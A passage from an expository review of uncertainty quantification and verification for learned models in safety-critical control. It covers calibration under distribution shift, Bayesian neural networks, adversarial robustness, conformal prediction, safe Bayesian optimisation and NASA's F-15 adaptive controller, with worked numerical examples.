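Recalibration divides the raw scores by a number chosen on familiar images, and that number stays the same when conditions change. If fog reduces accuracy from 95% to 70% on images with the same raw scores, the corrected confidence is still 95%. On the advertising records, recalibration made the median Brier score slightly worse. Deep ensembles performed best on most measures, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

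Language models show a similar pattern in *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which fine-tunes a model with a probability distribution over a small set of added weights. A method applied after training gave better calibration than this Bayesian training on familiar questions and small shifts. The Bayesian model was better calibrated in three of four more distant subjects, but its calibration errors there were still about 11 to 17 percentage points.

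Tests on engineering measurements are more relevant to control systems than tests on distorted photographs. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) compared 12 methods on seven data sets. In one, they trained models to predict the remaining life of jet engines with a compressor fault, then tested them on engines that could also have a fan fault. In others, the test conditions were hotter or faster than anything in the training data. Each method gave intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. Under the most severe shifts, the 11 methods that always gave an interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%.

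Tuning didn't solve the problem. Lawal and colleagues adjusted each method's settings using only the original conditions, as an engineer would have to before deployment. Improvements under those conditions predicted improvements under mild shift but had almost no relation to performance under severe shift.

### Weights that the data never constrain

In the large 2021 experiment with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, more exact Bayesian inference did worse than a single network on some corrupted images. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time, against 69% for the single network. This is surprising, because keeping every explanation that fits the training data might be expected to help under shift. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explained the result in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*.

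The simplest example uses images of handwritten digits, in which the corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has a brightness of zero, so the network multiplies the weight attached to it by zero. Every value of that weight fits the training data equally well, so the weight's posterior is identical to its prior. In ordinary training, the penalty on large weights pushes this weight to zero.

Suppose noise gives 100 such pixels a brightness of 0.5, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1. In a sample from the posterior, the noise adds a random amount to a network unit's input, with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.5 = 5. These amounts average zero, so in a linear model they would cancel across samples and only the stated uncertainty would grow, which is what an engineer wants. But a ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs, so with no other input, its average output is about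 2 instead of 0. Later layers receive this false signal, and averaging over more samples doesn't remove it. The single network ignores the noisy pixels because its weights for them are zero.

The problem extends to any weighted sum of inputs that never varies in training. For example, a network might receive readings from two altimeters that agreed on every training flight. The data determine the effect of their shared reading but not the effect of a difference between them. When one altimeter fails, the Bayesian network applies random weights to the difference. The model contains weights that would handle the failure well, so it isn't misspecified, but the training data don't favour those weights.

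It also explains why less exact methods can do better. Each member of a deep ensemble comes from ordinary training, so its unused weights are near zero. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) compared nine approximate methods for identifying sleep stages from electrical recordings. The networks were trained on ordinary mice and tested on mice with narcolepsy, mice from other laboratories, and rats. Averaging generally improved accuracy and calibration on the unfamiliar recordings, but only modestly on familiar ones. Methods that combined separately trained networks did best. Most of the nine methods started from an ordinarily trained network, so these results don't contradict the failure of more exact inference.

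A more direct fix is to use a prior that draws on information about the inputs. Izmailov and colleagues gave the first layer's weights a small prior variance in directions where the training inputs barely vary. This keeps the weights for the black corner pixels close to zero. The new prior made Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles on many distorted images, although they still did worse than a single network on photographs with altered contrast. Replacing the Gaussian prior with heavier-tailed ones didn't solve the problem. Sharpening the posterior improved results for some kinds of noise but worsened them for other distortions.

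*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a prior that depends on the new input as well as the training inputs, so the posterior can change when the new input is unusual. Such a prior can express a designer's belief that predictions should become less certain far from the data, but it doesn't add information about what happens there.

### Adversarial inputs

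An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail, usually an image changed too little for a person to notice. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate how its output responds to each pixel and adjust the pixels accordingly.

Researchers had reasons to hope that Bayesian networks would resist such attacks. Altered images might fall outside the training data, where different sets of weights disagree and the network's uncertainty is high. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) cites experiments in which this happened with networks trained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They also had a mathematical argument that, with unlimited data and very large networks, the slopes an attacker follows cancel out in the Bayesian average.

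Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* that a Bayesian network was much more robust than an ordinary one, and suggested using the posterior to warn of malicious activity. But they had created the adversarial images to fool an ordinary network. Their result shows that those images transferred poorly to the Bayesian network, and an attacker who targets the Bayesian network directly might do better.

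Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, tested that possibility. They first examined the code behind several earlier claims of robustness and found mistakes in how the researchers had run the attacks. Once these were corrected, the evidence disappeared. They then attacked the average prediction of networks trained with four Bayesian methods, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Fairly simple attacks defeated all four, so poor approximation of the posterior can't be the whole explanation.

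The networks' uncertainty didn't reliably reveal the altered images either, even when the attack was designed only to cause errors, not to avoid detection. In another test, Feng and colleagues altered ordinary images so that the networks rejected them as unfamiliar. If an aircraft switches to a backup whenever uncertainty is high, an attacker could use such images to force the switch at a bad moment.

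Feng and colleagues say that adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, is the only approach that has stayed robust in tests against attacks of the usual strength. Mathematical guarantees exist, but only for much smaller changes to the image. Developers can combine adversarial training with a Bayesian network, but the protection then comes from the adversarial training.

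### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a system could detect every out-of-distribution input, a backup could take over before the network's errors mattered. Ovadia and colleagues found that, with most methods, networks trained on digits gave confident answers when shown images of something else. They also trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then tested them on a mix that included sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, answers given with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time. *Trust Issues* (2020) reached a similarly negative conclusion for tabular medical data.

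A Bayesian neural network gives the probability of an output for a given input, but it doesn't estimate how common that input is. Its uncertainty rises far from the training data only if the sets of weights that fit the data make different predictions there, which Bayes' rule doesn't ensure. Lawal and colleagues point out that ReLU networks continue in straight lines beyond their training data, so the members of an ensemble may continue in the same direction and agree on a wrong answer. In their tests, ensembles gave wider intervals where their errors were larger, but the intervals were too narrow.

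A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model of an unknown function that gives a mean and a standard deviation at every input. It becomes less certain away from its data, at a rate that depends on the designer's assumptions about how smooth the function is. In Lawal and colleagues' severe tests, different smoothness assumptions could change coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the model's intervals, by up to 47 percentage points in either direction. Some intervals contained every true value only because they were twice as wide as the full range of possible results.

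Researchers often report detection performance as the probability that an unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) reports values of 0.75 to 0.96 for Bayesian linear regression applied to features from trained networks, in tests on text, photographs and measurements of wine. A safety system also needs few false alarms. If both groups of uncertainty scores follow Gaussians of equal width, a detector with a value of 0.96 catches about 56% of unfamiliar inputs when it raises false alarms on 1% of familiar ones, and only about 11% when it raises them on one in 10,000.

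Sørensen and colleagues found that averaging often helped to identify unfamiliar recordings and faulty signals, but not recordings on which human experts disagreed.

Some changes don't make the inputs look unfamiliar. One of Lawal and colleagues' data sets came from a low-cost air-quality sensor. They trained models on readings from before December and tested them on winter readings. For each measurement, no more than 1.6% of the winter values fell outside the earlier range, but cold weather and ageing had changed the relation between the sensor's signal and the true amount of carbon monoxide. A detector that examines only the inputs can't reliably find such a change, so an engineer needs some true values to compare with the predictions.

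### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It sets the width of an interval from errors the model has actually made, so it doesn't depend on the model's own probabilities. The usual version has four steps:

1. Train any model on part of the data and set aside n other examples for calibration.
2. Measure the model's error on each calibration example and sort the errors by size, smallest first.
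3. Choose a permitted miss rate α and find the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this error q.
4. For a new input, give the prediction plus or minus q.

Suppose a camera system estimates height during landing, and engineers calibrate it on 99 landings with one estimate from each. For 95% coverage, they need the error at position 100 × 0.95 = 95. If that error is 6 ft, every future estimate gets an interval of plus or minus 6 ft. The guarantee is

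P(true value lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α

The conformal guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99, so it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95. This argument doesn't rely on the model's internal assumptions, so the guarantee holds even if the model is misspecified. For the helicopter above the roof edge, a model that predicts readings of 5 m has errors of about 5 m, and its conformal interval runs from roughly 0 m to 10 m. That interval is too wide to guide a landing, but it no longer implies that the height is known precisely.

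Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee doesn't hold under distribution shift. Without shift, the conformal methods that Lawal and colleagues tested covered at least 94.6% of true values on every data set, close to the 95% target. Under the severe shifts, the conformal methods that always gave an interval failed, as did the non-conformal methods.

Weighted conformal prediction can correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. If foggy landings are ten times as common in use as in the calibration data, each foggy calibration landing gets ten times its usual weight. The engineer must know or estimate these ratios. When the calibration data contain too little that resembles the new input, the method returns an infinite interval, which rules out no values.

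In the severe tests, the weighted method gave no answer for 85% of inputs on average. When it did answer, coverage was near the target overall but only 67% for the few predictions about the strength of old concrete. Refusing to answer can be the right response if the aircraft has another way to continue. But weights based on the inputs can't correct for a change like the one in the air-quality sensor. The winter inputs look ordinary, so the method still gives an answer even though its guarantee no longer holds.

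### Why average coverage is not enough

Conformal prediction needs many calibration examples to produce a finite interval at a low miss rate. With 99 calibration landings, any permitted miss rate below 1% requires the 100th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the interval is infinite. A finite interval requires at least 9,999,999 landings for a miss rate of 1 in 10 million, and nearly a billion for 1 in a billion.

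The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. A particular set of 99 landings may contain unusually small errors and produce intervals that are too narrow. If the errors vary continuously, true coverage varies across sets of this size with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) addresses this by using the engineer's actual calibration set to calculate how plausible it is that a chosen setting keeps the risk below the limit. It also allows for covariate shift, but the guarantee must then account for errors in the estimated ratios and for any change in the relation between inputs and outputs.

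Intervals can have exactly 95% coverage overall and still fail in a dangerous condition. Suppose low sun blinds the camera on one landing in 1,000. If the intervals contain the true height on 95.1% of other landings and never when the sun is low, overall coverage is still 95%. Lawal and colleagues therefore recommend reporting coverage for separate groups. Under the milder shifts they tested, coverage in the worst group was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. Engineers can test low-sun landings separately if they have thought of the hazard and have enough examples of it.

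Errors that occur together are more dangerous than the same number of scattered errors. Suppose the camera takes 200 images on each approach, and its intervals contain the true height in 95% of images. The misses could be scattered, with ten on every approach, and a navigation filter may be able to reject them. They could also all fall on one approach in 20, where every interval would be wrong.

Correlation also reduces calibration evidence. Engineers might collect 20,000 images from 100 approaches, but if low sun affects one approach in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 includes it. Putting images from the same approach in both the training and calibration sets would make the intervals look even more reliable. Lawal and colleagues avoided this mistake with the jet engines by keeping all the measurements from each engine together. If engineers do the same with approaches and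 record only the largest error on each one, they can make the calibration examples exchangeable again. The 20,000 images then count as 100 examples, which can't support a miss rate below about 1% per approach.

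## Learned Bayesian models inside the control loop

When a controller acts on a learned model, the model's errors affect which situations the machine ends up in. If a drone's model underestimates the turbulence behind a building, the controller may fly it there, where the model has no data. A Bayesian model can help because it indicates where its predictions are uncertain, so the controller can avoid risky actions or approach them in small steps. Researchers have proved safety guarantees for such controllers, but the proofs rely on facts about the machine that engineers usually can't establish, and most tests have been in simulation.

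### Predicting an untested setting

Gaussian processes are the usual choice when each test is expensive. The designer first picks a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the unknown function's values at x and x′ and so determines how smooth the function should be. If the prior mean is zero, the posterior mean and variance at a new input x are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

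Here y is the list of readings and σ² is the variance of their noise. K is the matrix of kernel values for each pair of tested inputs, k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each tested input, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose an engineer is tuning an autopilot that has numbered gain settings. The unknown function is the safety margin at each setting, which is how many degrees the bank angle stays below its limit during a test flight. The margin is negative if the aircraft exceeds the limit. Before any tests, the margin at each setting has a mean of 0° and a standard deviation of 1°. The kernel gives a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring settings and 0.41 between settings two apart. Test flights measure a margin of 1.2° at setting 1 and 0.8° at setting 3, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1°.

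Setting 2 is equally close to both tests, so each reading gets the same weight, 0.8 / (1.01 + 0.41) = 0.563.

mean = 0.563 × (1.2 + 0.8) = 1.13°

variance = 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.563 = 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.31°

At setting 4, outside the tested range, the same formulas give a mean of 0.44° and a standard deviation of 0.57°. As with a Kalman filter, the standard deviation does not depend on the readings.

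A safe controller tries a setting only if the predicted range, the mean plus or minus β standard deviations, stays inside the limits. With β = 2, the lower end of the range is 0.5° at setting 2, so the controller may try it. At setting 4 the lower end is −0.7°, so it may not. After a flight at setting 2, the controller recalculates the ranges using the new reading, which may make other settings acceptable.

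SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses this rule to search for the best setting. It starts from settings engineers know are safe. In each round it uses the bounds to enlarge the safe set, then tests the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best or might enlarge the set further. Researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune robot controllers, deep brain stimulation and a particle accelerator.

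### The error bound and the norm

If the true function were a random draw from the Gaussian process, its value at any one setting would lie within two standard deviations of the mean about 95% of the time. A safety guarantee has to cover one particular machine, whose function is fixed but unknown, and the bound must hold at every setting and after every test:

P(|f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜ sₜ(x) for all x and t) ≥ 1 − δ

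The probability δ of failure comes only from the noise in the readings. Mathematicians have proved that this holds if

βₜ = B + (R/σ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/σ²) / δ))

R describes the size of the real noise. The determinant (det) grows as tests add information. B is an upper limit on the unknown function's norm, which measures how large and wavy the function is relative to the kernel. For a function built from kernels, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), the squared norm is Σ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

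Nobody can observe the norm, and the readings give only a lower bound on it. In the autopilot example, ignoring noise, the smallest-norm function that passes through both readings has a norm of about 1.25. A function that also passes through both but dips to −1° at setting 2 has a norm of at least 7. The two test flights can't show which function is correct, yet setting 2 is safe under one and unsafe under the other.

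With R = σ and δ = 1%, the second term of β in this example is 5.2. If the engineer assumes that B = 2, then β = 7.2 and the range at setting 2 reaches well below zero, so the controller isn't allowed to try even the setting between two safe ones. Reducing δ to one in a billion raises the second term only from 5.2 to 7.7. A tiny failure probability therefore requires little extra caution on paper, but δ doesn't include the chance that B is too small.

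Because rigorous bounds were so conservative, developers usually set β to a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, derived a tighter bound that engineers can calculate from their data. The bound still required B, and they left deriving B from engineering knowledge to future work.

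### Guessing the norm

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong guess in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). They generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with different noise each time. A run counted as unsafe if it tested at least one input where the function's value was below the safety threshold. Where they used the formula for β, they set δ to 1%.

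| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 89% |
| Norm guessed as 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 89% |
| True norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| Norm guessed as 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 91% |

With the norm guessed as 2.5, an average of 0.86% of runs were unsafe, which is below the limit of 1%. On the worst function, however, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs were unsafe, and an engineer's one machine could behave like that function. Guessing high avoided unsafe tests in this experiment, but with a guess of 20, most runs never started. The kernel can also be wrong, and assuming that the function varied four times more slowly than it did led to unsafe tests.

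Fiedler and colleagues conclude that, in realistic cases, engineers currently cannot derive a numerical limit on the norm from what they know. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes from this that nobody can currently ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice.

Their alternative, LoSBO, replaces the norm with two quantities that have a physical meaning: the largest possible noise E, and the steepest slope L that the function can have. If a reading y at one setting satisfies

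y − E − L × distance ≥ threshold

then the setting at that distance is safe. Suppose the noise in the autopilot example never exceeds 0.1° and the margin changes by at most 0.8° per setting. The 1.2° reading at setting 1 guarantees a margin of at least 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.3° at setting 2. From setting 3, the guarantee for setting 4 is only −0.1°, so the controller may not try it. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to test next, but a mistake in it can only slow the search.

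LoSBO's perfect record in the table depends on knowing the slope. Fiedler and colleagues calculated the steepest slope from the artificial function and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. They point out that estimating it from tests wouldn't solve the problem, because those tests would already have to be safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that finding the slope is about as hard as finding the norm. But for some machines physics limits the slope, and control engineers have long experience with such limits, so LoSBO's assumption is at least easier to discuss and check.

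Other researchers estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this during the search, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. Such a proof must still assume something about the untested region, because readings alone can't rule out a dip between them.

### Planning with a Bayesian neural network

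Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets, so some researchers use Bayesian neural networks to learn how a machine's next state depends on its present state and the controller's action. In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) calculate a lower bound on the probability that a controller reaches a goal within a set time without entering an unsafe area.

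The method works backwards from the end, as the designers of ACAS X did. It divides the possible states into small boxes and gives the boxes in the goal a probability of 1. For a box one step earlier, it draws sets of weights from the posterior and calculates every state the machine could reach from that box with those or similar weights. Suppose weights with 95% of the posterior probability always lead to boxes whose lower bound is at least 0.9. The bound for the earlier box is then 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, minus an allowance for noise. To design a controller, the method repeats the calculation for 100 possible actions in each box and keeps the action with the highest bound.

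They tested the method on a simulated puck that has to slide around obstacles. They first trained a controller by trial and error, then replaced its actions with the ones that gave the highest bounds.

| Obstacle layout | Simulated runs that succeeded | Average guaranteed probability | States with any guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | 79% → 94% | 0.21 → 0.79 | 64% → 81% |
| Three obstacles | 81% → 94% | 0.19 → 0.60 | 48% → 62% |
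| Five interleaved triangles | 82% → 100% | 0.19 → 0.71 | 19% → 91% |

The last row shows the study's main result, that the method can certify more than four times as many states. This is a generous use of "certify", because a state counts if its guaranteed probability is above zero. The average guarantee rises from 0.19 to 0.71, which is a large improvement but still allows up to a 29% chance of failure.

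The puck's state has only four numbers, two for position and two for velocity, but checking 50 time steps took six hours on 90 processor cores, and designing the controller took eight hours. Dividing each number's range into m parts gives m⁴ boxes for the puck and m¹² for a machine whose state has twelve numbers, so the method can't cover a full aircraft model this way. Wicker and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.5 for a 48-dimensional version, but only for one step ahead.

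The guarantee also applies to the learned model and not directly to the real machine. Wicker and colleagues compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with variational inference on the layout with one obstacle. Variational inference gave 5 to 10 times less epistemic uncertainty, and the average guarantee for the original controller was 0.40, compared with 0.21 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They attribute the difference to variational inference's known tendency to understate uncertainty, which means that a less accurate posterior can produce a higher guarantee.

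### BC-MPPI

Some controllers must choose a new action many times a second. One common method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), makes small random changes to the current plan, simulates hundreds or thousands of the resulting trajectories, and averages the changes, giving more weight to those whose trajectories score better on the controller's objective. The controller carries out the first action of the averaged plan and then repeats the process.

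Ezeji, Ziegltrum and colleagues (2025), in *BC-MPPI*, multiply each trajectory's weight by the probability that it satisfies the constraints, such as keeping clear of an obstacle:

weight ∝ exp(−J/λ) × Π Φ(−mⱼ/sⱼ)

J is the trajectory's cost, and λ sets how strongly the cost matters. For each constraint j, a Bayesian neural network predicts a violation score with mean mⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ, where a positive score means a violation. Φ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below the given value. With a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the trajectory satisfies the constraint with probability 0.98. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 4, the probability falls to 0.69, so the controller favors trajectories that the network predicts are safe with less uncertainty.

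Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the constraints are independent, and Ezeji and colleagues give no argument for this. Suppose a drone flies through a narrow gap with a 40% chance of hitting the left wall and a 40% chance of hitting the right one. The product gives a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% chance of safe passage, but if the drone can't hit both walls, the true chance is 20%. The product can also make a fairly safe trajectory look dangerous if one gust would push the drone into every obstacle at once.

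The formula also applies to the sampled trajectories rather than their average. If half the safe trajectories pass to the left of a pillar and half to the right, their average may lead straight into it.

Ezeji and colleagues tested BC-MPPI on a simulated quadrotor with 3 to 15 obstacles, comparing it with two baselines. One baseline, which only added a penalty to the cost of unsafe trajectories, never reached the target. The other, classic MPPI, effectively discards high-cost trajectories. BC-MPPI stayed farther from stationary obstacles than classic MPPI did when the number of obstacles was low or moderate. With moving obstacles, the two kept similar clearances, but BC-MPPI had fewer collisions in the most complex scenarios and stayed a few centimetres closer to the target on average.

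However, the controller ran at a lower frequency than classic MPPI in nearly all scenarios, because the neural network has to evaluate the trajectories. A drone flying at 10 m/s travels 20 cm between commands if it receives 50 a second, but 1 m if it receives 10 a second, so a slower controller may react too late to a moving obstacle.

The network itself predicted the violation score poorly, explaining only about 8% of its variation on simulated flights kept out of training. Ezeji and colleagues consider this good enough for weighting trajectories, and the collision results partly support that view. But they measured distances, collisions and speed, and did not test whether trajectories with a stated 98% chance of being safe were safe 98% of the time.

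### NASA's F-15

In 2006, NASA flew a heavily modified F-15 fighter with an adaptive neural network designed to keep the aircraft controllable after damage or a failed control surface. The main controller compared the aircraft's response with the desired one, and the network changed its weights in flight to reduce the difference.

For the same programme, researchers developed a Bayesian tool that put an error bar on the network's output. The tool was meant to estimate in real time how well the aircraft would handle and to pass this estimate to the pilot. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues describe the tool and results from simulation in *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*.

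The flight tests used a simpler protection, a "floating limiter" on the network's commands, which Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. The limiter let small, fast commands through and let large ones build up slowly. If a command moved too fast for too long or crossed an outer limit, the system disconnected the network. The network ran on a single computer without redundancy, so the limiter had to protect the aircraft against computer faults as well as bad learning.

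Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and tracked a target through a 3g turn. They rated handling on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 and separately rated pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections make the aircraft's swings worse. They did this with no failure, with a simulated failure, and with both the simulated failure and the network.

The results were mixed. One simulated failure sent half the normal stabilising signal to the canards, small surfaces near the nose, in the wrong direction. In formation flight, this worsened one pilot's oscillation rating from 1 to 4, and the network brought it back to 1. In another test, the left stabilator, part of the horizontal tail, was stuck 2° from its normal position. With the network on, the other pilot's pitch ratings worsened from 2.5 to 6 for precise tracking and from 2 to 4 for oscillation. When the stabilator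 was stuck in its normal position, the first pilot noticed a clear improvement only after about 30 seconds of adaptation.

These oscillations arise from the combined behaviour of the pilot, aircraft and controller, so an accurate error bar on the network's output might not have revealed them. Each command can be close to what the network was trained to produce even while the combined system oscillates.

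The programme remained an experiment. Its designers dropped their plans for supersonic flight, and these tests used the network at only one combination of altitude and speed. Two pilots' ratings can show whether a failure became easier to handle but can't establish a failure rate. Burken, Hanson and colleagues describe later changes to the adaptive method in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. NASA's next project studied whether a much simpler adaptive controller could pass traditional flight qualification and still improve safety.

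### From one step to an hour

A controller that is safe with 99.9% probability at each step may sound reliable. At 10 steps a second, however, it takes 36,000 steps an hour. If the steps are independent, the probability of an hour without a violation is

0.999³⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶

or about 2 chances in 10 million billion. The average hour would contain 36 violations. To keep the chance of any violation below one in a billion per hour, the probability at each step would have to be about 3 in 100 trillion.

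In flight, neighbouring steps share the same weather, sensors and model, so violations tend to cluster. Suppose each 10-second block is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, independently of the others. The chance that all 360 blocks in an hour are safe is then 0.999³⁶⁰, or 70%. If whole hours are either safe or unsafe, the chance of a safe hour is 99.9%. Both cases average 36 unsafe steps an hour, as does the case where every step is independent. An engineer who knows only that each step has a 99.9% chance of being safe can say almost nothing about the risk over an hour.

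Correlation makes an hour without violations more likely, but it also makes the violations that do occur last longer. An aircraft that can recover from a tenth of a second of bad commands may not survive ten seconds of them.

SafeOpt's bound avoids this multiplication because it covers all the steps of a run at once. Wicker and colleagues' calculation does multiply from step to step and, as is common in this field, draws new weights from the posterior at each step. But the same physical laws govern the whole trajectory. If 1% of the weight settings in the posterior predict a crash at every step and the rest predict none, drawing new weights each time gives a 39% chance of a crash within 50 steps, although the posterior implies only 1%.

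The error can also make the estimated risk too low. Suppose a steady wind pushes the puck 1 cm to one side at every step, the model gives left and right equal probability, and a wall is 20 cm to the right. Unless the controller corrects the drift, the puck has a 50% chance of hitting the wall within 50 steps. If the calculation redraws the wind's direction at each step, most of the pushes cancel out, and the calculated probability is about 0.5%.

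## Verifying components that output probabilities

Engineers verify ordinary software by giving it an input and comparing the output with the one the requirements specify. This is harder for a component that outputs probabilities, because nobody knows which probability is correct for a given input. Non-determinism, which people often blame, is an easier problem, since the word covers several different properties and engineers can remove most of them. Mathematical tools can still prove useful facts about these components, but mostly for small networks and always under assumptions that themselves need evidence.

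### Four things called non-deterministic

A fixed function is deterministic even if its output is a probability. For example, a trained network with a softmax output gives the same probabilities whenever it receives the same input, so engineers can repeat any test exactly.

Inference that draws random samples makes tests harder to repeat. Suppose a Bayesian neural network draws 50 sets of weights each time it processes a runway image, and each set has a 95% chance of classifying that image as "clear" rather than "obstructed". The share of "clear" results then varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If the aircraft continues its approach only when the share is at least 95%, the same image will pass on some runs and fail on others.

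Storing one set of draws removes this variation. Restarting the random number generator from the same seed for every image also works, but seeding it once at power-up does not, because the draws for an image then depend on how many images came before it. Either remedy makes the component repeatable but does not guarantee that it is accurate. If the 50 draws represent the distribution poorly, they will do so on every flight, so engineers have to test the exact set the component will use.

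Numerical results can vary between processors because rounding depends on the order of operations. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many cores, and another chip may add the parts in a different order. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the decision when two options have nearly equal scores. Engineers can use the same order of operations everywhere or use integer arithmetic, and they can run the tests on the processor and compiled program that will be used in flight.

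A system that keeps learning in service no longer computes the function that engineers tested last month. This is true even if the system is repeatable, meaning that replaying its whole history from the same starting weights gives the same outputs. Freezing the weights solves the problem, and developers can still use recorded flight data to train and test a new version on the ground. If the purpose is to learn in flight, as it was on NASA's F-15, engineers have to instead limit what the learned part can command.

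### No correct value to test against

A tester checking a program that converts feet to metres knows that 1,000 ft must give 304.8 m. But if a camera system pointed at a clear runway outputs a 93% probability that the runway is clear, the tester can't say whether 93% is right, because 80% or 99% would also be consistent with a clear runway.

For a small model, the tester can calculate the answer Bayes' rule requires. With the invented figures for the engine-fire warning, the program should output about 9%, and any other answer is a bug. This checks the arithmetic but not the assumption that fires happen on 1 flight in 100,000. For a large Bayesian neural network, even the arithmetic is hard to check, because nobody can compute the exact posterior.

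A requirement can instead be statistical, such as a minimum standard of calibration. In a test on 1,000 images that the system rates as 93% likely to show a clear runway, the observed share of clear runways has a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, so the test can distinguish 93% from 90% but not from 92.5%. The test also does not establish whether the output for any particular image is reasonable.

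The alternative is to bound the output over a region of inputs. An engineer might require the probability of "clear" to stay above 50% for every image in which each pixel's brightness differs by at most 1% from that in a given clear image. This requirement rules out unacceptable probabilities without specifying the correct one. It covers far more images than anyone could test and is precise enough to prove.

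### Adding up the safe weights

For a Bayesian neural network, such a proof has to cover the possible weights as well as the possible inputs. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, start from a set T of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs. They define probabilistic robustness as the posterior probability of drawing weights w that keep the output acceptable for every input in T:

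P_safe = P(f_w(x) ∈ S for every x in T)

They calculate bounds on this probability in three steps:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and put a box around it, so that each weight can vary by a chosen margin.
2. Calculate a range that contains every output the network could give for any weights in the box and any input in T.
3. If the whole range is acceptable, add the box's posterior probability to the lower bound. If the whole range is unacceptable, subtract that probability from the upper bound, which starts at 1.

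A simple example is a network that only multiplies its input by one weight. The weight's posterior is Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the output must exceed 1 for every input from 0.9 to 1.1.

| Box of weights | Range of outputs | Result | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.45 to 0.99 | Unsafe | 0.013 |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 1.08 to 1.65 | Safe | 0.104 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.35 to 2.75 | Safe | 0.683 |
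| 2.5 to 3.5 | 2.25 to 3.85 | Safe | 0.157 |

The probabilities of the safe boxes add up to 0.944, and excluding the unsafe box leaves at most 0.987, so the robustness lies between these values. The exact robustness is 0.962, the probability that the weight exceeds 1.11. Using more boxes would narrow the gap between the bounds.

In a network with several layers, the range for one layer becomes the input to the next. The simplest method keeps only the smallest and largest value at each point in the network and discards how the values are related. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, this method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for x − x, although the answer is always zero. Linear bound propagation keeps upper and lower bounds that are straight-line functions of earlier values. These bounds are usually tighter but take longer to compute.

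The number of weights is the main obstacle. If the approximate posterior treats the weights as independent Gaussians, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities for each weight. A margin of 2.5 standard deviations captures 98.76% of the probability for one weight, but for a thousand weights it captures only 0.9876¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in a million. A single box needs a margin of about 4.3 standard deviations to hold 98% of the probability for a thousand weights, and wider boxes give looser output ranges.

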